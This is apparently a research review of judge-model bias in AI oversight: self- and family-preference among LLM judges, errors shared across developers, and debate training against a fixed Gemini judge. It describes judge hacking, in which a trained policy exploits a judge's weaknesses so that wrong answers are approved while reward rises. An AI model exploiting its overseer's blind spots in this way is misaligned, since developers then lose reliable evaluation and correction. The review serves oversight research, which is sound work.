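$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

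where $\sigma$ converts a difference in quality into a probability of winning and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all requests. In practice, it is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold panel gives it. For Qwen2.5-72B in the example above, that is −2.2 points.

The measure depends on a reliable gold panel. When people judged 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with the panel on 74. More seriously, the score also rises when a judge is bad at judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points when it compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If its answers deserved to win 5% of the time, a judge that chose at random would pick them 50% of the time and score 45 points without any favouritism. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased (the 14B version of Qwen scored only 2.1), but part of that trend may arise because larger models are better judges.

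Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the reference. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then rated the answers too. In slightly simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\text{rating}=a_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}]+\text{error}.$$

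Here $S$ is the human score, $a_j$ is judge $j$'s general leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its ratings follow the human ones. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The extra score judge $j$ gives its own outputs is $\gamma_j$, and the extra score judges in family $F$ give to other models in that family is $\lambda_F$. A judge whose ratings barely track quality gets a low $\beta_j$, which helps separate incompetence from bias.

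This method assumes that people and models otherwise favour the same qualities. If Claude judges favoured a certain style more than people did, and Claude models wrote in that style, the equation would count the difference as family bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this for length, and their estimates barely changed.

A third method needs no reference judgments. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from every pair of those families. This gave 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. The answers from a judge's own family always came from another model in that family, so the experiment measures family preference separately from self-preference.

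Each comparison had one point to share out. The judge saw the two answers in both orders, and if it picked a different winner each time, each answer received half a point. The averages for two of the families show how the correction works:

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Score from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average score that judge gave the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Average score from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
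| Uncorrected preference (row 1 − row 2) | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Corrected preference (row 1 − row 3) | +0.076 | +0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favour their own family by 7.6 percentage points once the figures are corrected for answer quality. The correction compares how different judges rated the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. The uncorrected figures make the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and Yi's were the weakest. Across the four families, the uncorrected measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength, so it mostly measured quality.

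The Yi judge may have been undiscerning rather than partial. A judge that ignored content entirely would give every family 0.5, which for Yi would look like a lift of 7.9 points. The judges from the other three families gave their own family more than 0.5 and more than the other judges did, so a lack of discernment can't explain those results.

### Which judges showed a preference

In the crossed panel, the corrected lift was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues also had two researchers compare some of the answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding these human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

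The average slightly overstates how far a judge departs from neutrality. When a Gemma judge favours Gemma, it gives Qwen fewer points, which makes the Qwen judge look more generous to Qwen by comparison. Judges gave their own family 55.1% of the available points on average, about 5 percentage points more than the 50% a neutral panel would give.

The order of the answers influenced these judges more than family did. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, will contradict itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Rates above 50% therefore mean that a judge is following the order. Contradictory verdicts count as ties, which dilutes any family preference. Among consistent verdicts, the lift was 21 points, although far more of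 these came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias in the GPT and Claude judges but none in the Llama and Mistral judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on whether they stuck to the source material. The biases were small, around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but they were about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

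Much newer models showed a clear self-preference in a medical study. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work, then ranked all eight models' answers without seeing who wrote them. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and the largest possible difference was seven positions.

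All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. The result is least certain for the two Qwen judges, because their answers usually came last and careless ranking tends to move a last-placed answer up. Claude Opus 5's answers usually came first, so careless ranking would have moved them down.

Judges also ranked their family's answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so by itself it can't show that siblings favour each other. But if judges had no preference for their siblings' answers, including those rankings should have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6. If both judges in a family count equally, the two averages imply that a sibling ranked an answer about 1.2 positions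 higher than outsiders did, and the model that wrote it ranked it about 1.4 positions higher. Preference for siblings would then be almost as strong as self-preference.

### Hidden names and missing rubrics

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does very little to prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with each answer labelled with its model's name. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so its cause must be mostly in the answers themselves.

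The rubric made little difference either. In the main test, the judges scored five qualities, including accuracy and clinical usefulness, before ranking the answers. On 100 questions, the researchers removed these criteria and asked the judges only to rank the answers by overall quality. The average preference was 1.26 positions, and only Qwen3.8-27B's preference was no longer clearly above zero.

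Scores and rankings gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and most competing answers a lower one. An experiment that measures only absolute scores could therefore miss a preference that determines which answer wins.

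The medical results still lack an independent standard because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. The model that wrote an answer may therefore sometimes have ranked it more accurately than the other judges did. Answer length also had an influence similar in size to self-preference, and doubling it was associated with a gain of 1.31 positions.

### Changing the judge on a benchmark

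Researchers can also check for this problem by having a different model judge the same answers and seeing whether the ranking changes. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) did this when comparing systems that give AI assistants long-term memory of their users. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 7,700 answers again, and the ranking stayed the same. The two judges agreed closely on every system, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

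This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one judge, but weak evidence against family preference. The memory systems used the same underlying language model, so a judge that favoured that model's writing would have raised all their scores. The differences between systems were also large. On one benchmark, Li's system answered 78.8% of questions correctly, compared with 72.7%, 69.7% and 55.5% for three rivals.

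A change of judge had more effect on *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether an assistant acts on needs that the user has implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 was the original judge. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, judge seven models' answers in 50 of the dialogues. These are the overall scores, in percent, for four of the seven:

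| Model | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

The GPT judge ranked GPT-5.5 first, and the other two judges ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. This difference is not conclusive, because each score is uncertain by 6 or 7 points in either direction and the Claude judge scored the two models less than a point apart.

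The correction used for the crossed panel is more informative here. GPT-5.5 scored about 7 points higher when its relative judged it than when the other two judges did. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored about 5 and 7 points higher when they judged themselves. General leniency doesn't explain these gaps, since the three judges gave average scores within about a point of one another across all seven models. The GPT-5.5 figure is the most relevant to oversight because it comes from an older model judging its successor.

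GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges on the hardest part of the benchmark, which tests whether the assistant offers anything useful after the user says the task is finished. But its lead was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, compared with 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. Harfi and colleagues treat the smaller leads as the more cautious estimates. Even those may reflect some family preference, because GPT-5.4 wrote the marking criteria that all three judges used.

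### Why judges might prefer their relatives

The best-supported explanation is that judges favour familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and it predicts text like its own more easily. Awuni and colleagues measured this for the first 400 characters of every answer. Judges gave each token a typical probability of about 0.50 in answers from related models and 0.25 in answers from other families. They also tended to prefer the answer that was more predictable to them. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%.

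This is only a correlation. Related models may have similar criteria for what a good answer should contain, which would make a relative's answer both more predictable and more highly rated.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both competing answers in the same style while keeping the meaning roughly the same. When the answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Style therefore seems to account for part of self-preference. But the rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, which would lower an unreliable judge's DBG score anyway. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict which answers judges preferred, though that measure may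 have missed features such as lists and headings.

Shared training data could produce the same familiarity. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, after which their DBG scores were only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The paper reports this as a reduction but gives two different sets of figures for the comparison models, so the size of the reduction is unclear. The two models also may not have become fairer judges, because if they had learned to write alike, each might now rate the other's answers as highly as its own.

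In a related study of image captions, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models captioned 4,500 images and scored one another's captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, even after adjustment for how leniently each judge scored and how good each model's captions were. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, whose developers had reused parts of its design or training data. Four models that build on Qwen language models tended to favour one another too, in 9 of the 12 possible pairings of judge and captioner. About half of the pairings would show favouritism by chance, so the Qwen result is only suggestive.

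Koyama and colleagues did not vary the training data, so they could not show it was the cause. They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, strongly favoured each other. For this purpose, a judge's family may therefore include models from other companies, and those models might make similar mistakes as well as write in a similar style.

### When a small preference matters

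Family preference should largely cancel out when two copies of the same model debate, because the judge is equally related to both. It matters more when a judge compares systems from different families, or decides whether to approve work by a model from its own family. A preference for familiar text may not cancel out even between copies, because one copy could happen to write more like the judge and gain an advantage unrelated to whether it is right.

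The effect is greatest when a verdict is close. Awuni and colleagues' estimate of the family effect is close to a bias of $b=0.3$ in the formula behind the DBG score. A bias of that size raises the favoured answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 96% when the favoured answer is already clearly better. A modest bias therefore has little effect when answers differ clearly in quality, which may be why Li's ranking was so stable. Oversight schemes such as debate are intended for questions that the judge finds difficult, where close verdicts are likely to be common.

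Training a model on a judge's verdicts can also compound the effect of a small preference. None of these researchers trained a model on the verdicts they measured, but a simple calculation shows the risk. Suppose a model initially uses two equally accurate styles equally often, and each round of training raises the odds of the judge's preferred style by 1%. After 500 rounds the odds are about 145 to 1, so the model uses that style more than 99% of the time. If that style also makes errors harder to notice, the model becomes harder to supervise even though no single verdict was far wrong. Taking more votes from the same judge reduces random variation but doesn't remove the preference, and adding judges from other families helps only if they don't share it.

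## Mistakes that models from different developers share

A judge from another developer may have no family preference and still make the same mistakes as the model it supervises. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistakes of models from different developers overlap considerably, and that the overlap grows as models become more accurate.

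### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, which vision researchers introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models are always right or wrong together.

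Suppose a judge and a debater each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and give the same answer to 90% of the questions. Chance agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, so the score is $(0.90-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or about 0.69. The models disagree on 10% of the questions, and because they are equally accurate, each is wrong on half of these, or 5% of the set. The debater is wrong on 20% of the set in total, so both models are wrong on 15%. The judge therefore shares 75% of the debater's errors, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

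With more than two options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and error consistency still counts this as agreement. It also ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to fix both problems. It has the same form, $\kappa_p=(c^p_{\text{obs}}-c^p_{\text{exp}})/(1-c^p_{\text{exp}})$, with new definitions of the two quantities:

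$$c^p_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

$$c^p_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

$D$ is the set of $|D|$ questions, and $O(x)$ is the set of $|O(x)|$ options for question $x$. The two models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$. The first formula gives the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. In the second formula, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. This formula describes two unrelated models that are right as often as these two and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

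Two identical models can have a low CAPA score if they are uncertain about their answers. For example, if both give the correct answer a probability of 80% on every yes/no question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.68, so their CAPA is 0. CAPA can also count agreement between unrelated models as similarity, because they will often choose the same wrong answer when a question has one that is especially tempting.

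### Judges approve the mistakes they would make

In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine open models from four developers judge 39 models on 8,707 exam questions. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to compute each model's CAPA with each judge. The judges then decided, without an answer key, whether each written answer was correct.

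Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects real quality, because accurate models resemble a capable judge and also deserve high scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 (for Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.65 (for Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma judges) and was statistically significant for all nine judges. Similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy did not explain. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

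Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but a judge can behave this way without any preference. If it relies on its own knowledge, it will approve any wrong answer it would also have given.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated this effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A model's score is then how often it agrees with the judge. In the example above, the debater would score 90% instead of its true 80%, because it would gain the 15% of questions on which both models are wrong and lose the 5% on which only the judge is wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, it would score only 68%.

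In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating more accurate models is a particular problem for oversight schemes, which assume that the judge is weaker than the debaters. A judge that relies on its own answers cannot give a stronger model credit for a correct answer when the judge's own answer is wrong.

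Shared mistakes may also limit what a model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on correct answers, had them label new data, and trained larger models on those labels. The larger models improved by an average of 7.4 percentage points. They gained more on tasks where their errors were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. However, similarity varied mostly from task to task and very little between pairs of models on the same task, so the experiment offers little guidance on whether to choose a supervisor from another family.

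### How much the developer matters

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used results for 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, and for 71 models from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection. They then estimated how much various shared characteristics add to this agreement:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
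|---|---|---|
| Agreement if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Estimated agreement for unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if the developer is the same | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | +7.6 points | not available |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

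Models from different developers agree on wrong answers about 27 points more often than random choice would predict. Sharing a developer adds only 2 to 7 points. On these benchmarks, replacing a judge from the same developer with one from a different developer would probably remove only a small part of the overlap.

"Base architecture" here distinguishes designs such as Llama and Qwen2, even though both are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Open models with the same architecture are often fine-tuned versions of the same original model, so some of the 7.6 points probably comes from shared training.

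Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Pairing them as judge and debater would have done almost nothing to make their errors independent.

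In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers measured the models' errors against their own ratings. Sharing a developer made no clear difference to how similar two models' errors were.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of the exam benchmark and on most of a separate set of reasoning tasks. The trend also appeared with error consistency and with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, so the models' growing confidence can't fully explain it. One alternative measure, which compares the models' full probability distributions without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

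*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides a small counterexample. Across 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Models from different developers also make similar mistakes when they forecast events, a task that restricts their possible mistakes less than multiple-choice questions do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.74 and 0.75 for the other two pairs. Removing questions whose answers had probably leaked into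 the training data barely changed these figures. Spiro describes the three models as effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

The figures sound more striking than they are, because the same outcome is part of both errors. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625. The correlation between the errors is then

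$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.0625}=0.8,$$

even though the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports correlations of about 0.97 between the errors of GPT, Claude and Gemini models in estimating what people in nine countries value about their culture, and it calculates every error by subtracting the same survey results.

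Spiro's data contain some better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) treats the statistical problem more carefully, using 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, but a few extreme quantities inflated it, and more robust methods gave 0.64 to 0.67. Models also tend to miss very large and very small quantities in predictable directions, which creates a correlation, as shared outcomes do in forecasting. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest, which is consistent with the small effect of developer in Kim and colleagues' data.

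### Newer models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with each model answering every question five times. They objected that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, although a backup system matters when something fails. For each pair of models, they therefore considered only cases where at least one was wrong, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers coincide on each question.

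Some excess agreement remained after this correction, averaging roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was smaller between models that wrote less alike. Tieman and Markou measured similarity in writing by compressing the models' responses to open-ended prompts, since two texts with similar patterns compress well together. Excess agreement was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Similarity in the responses' meaning made almost no difference.

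A developer might be able to use this method to look for a more independent judge without an answer key. The relationship is modest, though, with a correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves oversight.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions that both got wrong. About 3 matches would be expected by chance, but with so few questions the difference is not statistically significant.

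### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models can fail on the same questions without having anything unusual in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly and get 60% of the hard half right, with independent errors. Each model is 80% accurate, and they are both right or both wrong on 76% of the questions, which gives an error consistency of $0.08/0.32=0.25$. Human test-takers would show the same pattern. Tieman and Markou's correction for tempting answers does not remove this effect, because their baseline still assumes that each model is equally likely to be wrong on every question.

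To check whether question difficulty alone explains why models make similar mistakes, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in each group, and slightly higher for the hardest questions. If difficulty were the only cause, similarity should mostly disappear among equally hard questions, so this is evidence that something else is involved.

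*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear depending on how an analyst accounts for question difficulty. Researchers usually infer that a question is hard when many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, and controlling for difficulty will remove the shared errors the researchers wanted to measure. Human results on the same questions would help, since they could reveal which questions are hard for models but easy for people.

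Mistakes in the answer key create another kind of false agreement. When two models give the right answer and the key is wrong, the benchmark records a shared error. The effect is small for weak models and large for strong ones. Imagine 1,000 yes/no questions, 40 of which have the wrong answer in the key, and two models whose real mistakes are independent:

| True accuracy of both models | Recorded errors they share | Share that independence predicts |
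|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 32% |
| 95% | 45% | 9% |

Wrong answer keys could therefore make errors appear to converge as models improve, even if the real errors stay independent. Wrong keys probably explain little of the trend in Goel and colleagues' study, since even a capable model such as Llama 3.1 70B answered only about half the exam questions correctly. They are a more serious problem when measuring current models, which make few real mistakes on older benchmarks.

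Several audits suggest that wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 37% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on a set of difficult images were on images whose labels appeared to be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks often copy wrong labels from older ones, so testing on a second benchmark may repeat the problem.

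Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, but the answer key gave a different one. The key may have been wrong or the models may have shared a mistake, and only a person checking the questions could tell which. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance.

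### Training data and fine-tuning

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, which may explain why the models share errors. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Spiro compared the models' biases with those of people who made forecasts on the same website before ChatGPT was released. Both the models and the people overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points, and their biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but the correlation is based on only five topics and narrowly misses statistical significance. If the models did learn their errors from human writing, human judges would share some of those errors.

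*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) identifies a mistake that models from two developers share. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome when all other factors stay the same. Their errors on 34 such estimates had a correlation of 0.96. Both models tended to give a factor's overall association with the outcome instead, which can be very different. For example, people who live near hospitals may be less healthy on average because they are older, even if the location itself has no effect. When the researchers removed this confusion from the errors, the correlation fell on real datasets but persisted in a test with randomised data. Both models could plausibly have picked up the confusion from text, where people often make the same mistake, but the study did not trace its origin.

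Fine-tuning may add to the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among models without this training. They suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. Alternatively, fine-tuning may make models more confident in their answers, which can raise CAPA even if the models make the same mistakes as before.

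### A model that is not a transformer

If shared errors come mainly from data, a model with a new architecture would probably still make many of them if it were trained on the same text. Goel and colleagues made a small, relevant comparison using a version of Mamba. A transformer can access all the earlier text when it predicts the next word, whereas Mamba compresses that text into a running summary of fixed size.

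They compared Falcon3 Mamba 7B with a transformer from the same developer and with two transformers from other companies. The table gives CAPA for each pair, before and after the developers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions:

| Pair | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
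| Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Falcon Mamba was more similar to the Falcon transformer than to the other companies' models. Goel and colleagues therefore suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

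The same figures are also what we would expect if architecture did make a difference. Falcon Mamba was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was, both before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the Falcon transformer was more similar to other companies' transformers than to its own developer's Mamba model.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture because the two Falcon models may also have differed in training data and accuracy. Goel and colleagues do not report that the two learned from the same text. They chose Llama and Mistral models whose accuracy was within 5% of Falcon Mamba's, but did not match the Falcon transformer in this way. If the transformer was more accurate, that alone could have raised its similarity to the Llama and Mistral models. The comparison also included only one Mamba model, in two versions.

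A proper test of whether architecture affects which mistakes models share would compare the mistakes of a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text, fine-tuned in the same way and matched for accuracy. It would also need two transformers trained on that text from different random starting points, to show how similar the mistakes are when the architecture stays the same. Both kinds of model would still learn by predicting text, so the result might not apply to an AI system that learned another way.

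*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) broke down the internal activity of a Mamba model and of Pythia, a transformer, into simpler features and found counterparts for 99.98% of those in the middle layers. The paper attributes this to the statistical structure of the training data. But it did not compare the models' mistakes, and two models can represent the same concepts and still use them differently.

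### From shared answers to shared verdicts

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. To show that similarity causes a judge to give higher scores, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests, and that format can itself create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from models' preference for certain answer letters, and it depended largely on one small Llama model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions.

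A judge in a debate also does a different job from a model answering a question alone. It may share the debater's mistake at first, then recognise it when an opponent points it out. However, Gemini Pro 1.5 found logical errors as a debater but failed to act on them as a judge. To measure how much shared mistakes weaken debate, researchers would need to collect wrong answers that judges accept on their own, show the judges a correct criticism of each, and compare how often related and unrelated judges change their verdicts.

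## Training debaters against a fixed judge from the same family

Training can magnify a judge's mistakes just as it magnifies a small preference for one style. Suppose a judge approves 90% of wrong answers written in a certain tone but only 30% of other wrong answers, and a model uses that tone in one wrong answer out of a thousand. In an evaluation, the tone adds only 0.06 percentage points to the share of wrong answers the judge approves. But if training leads the model to use the tone every time, the judge will approve 90% of its wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.

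Judge hacking requires a judge with a weakness and a policy (the model being trained) that occasionally exploits it, since reward can only reinforce what the policy already tries. In one run, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a policy against a judge that should have been easy to exploit, without first teaching the policy any of the loopholes being studied. The policy used them in only 5 of 76,800 answers, and they never became common. A result from one pairing of policy and judge may therefore not hold for another.

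### Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite

In the main debate training experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge's weights stayed fixed throughout. The researchers used the problems' known answers only to measure the results. On its own, Flash Lite solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

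In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the same policy also played the critic, and the judge's eight votes determined how the two roles split the reward. In a third condition, the researchers trained the policy directly on the correct answers, which gave an approximate upper limit.

They measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

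$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here the judge approves $a$ correct solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ correct solutions and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to write more persuasively, the judge might approve 68 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would still be 73%, but its MCC would drop to 0.25 because it would approve nearly every solution.

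### A higher peak and a slower decline

The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit.

The 45% figure is less precise than it looks. The upper limit comes from a single training run, and its 95% interval extends down to 75.85%. At that value, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The researchers also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of debate's lead.

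The difference after accuracy peaks matters more, because on a task without an answer key a developer could not tell when to stop training. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's MCC steadily declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained close to its peak. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use when the developer cannot tell when to stop.

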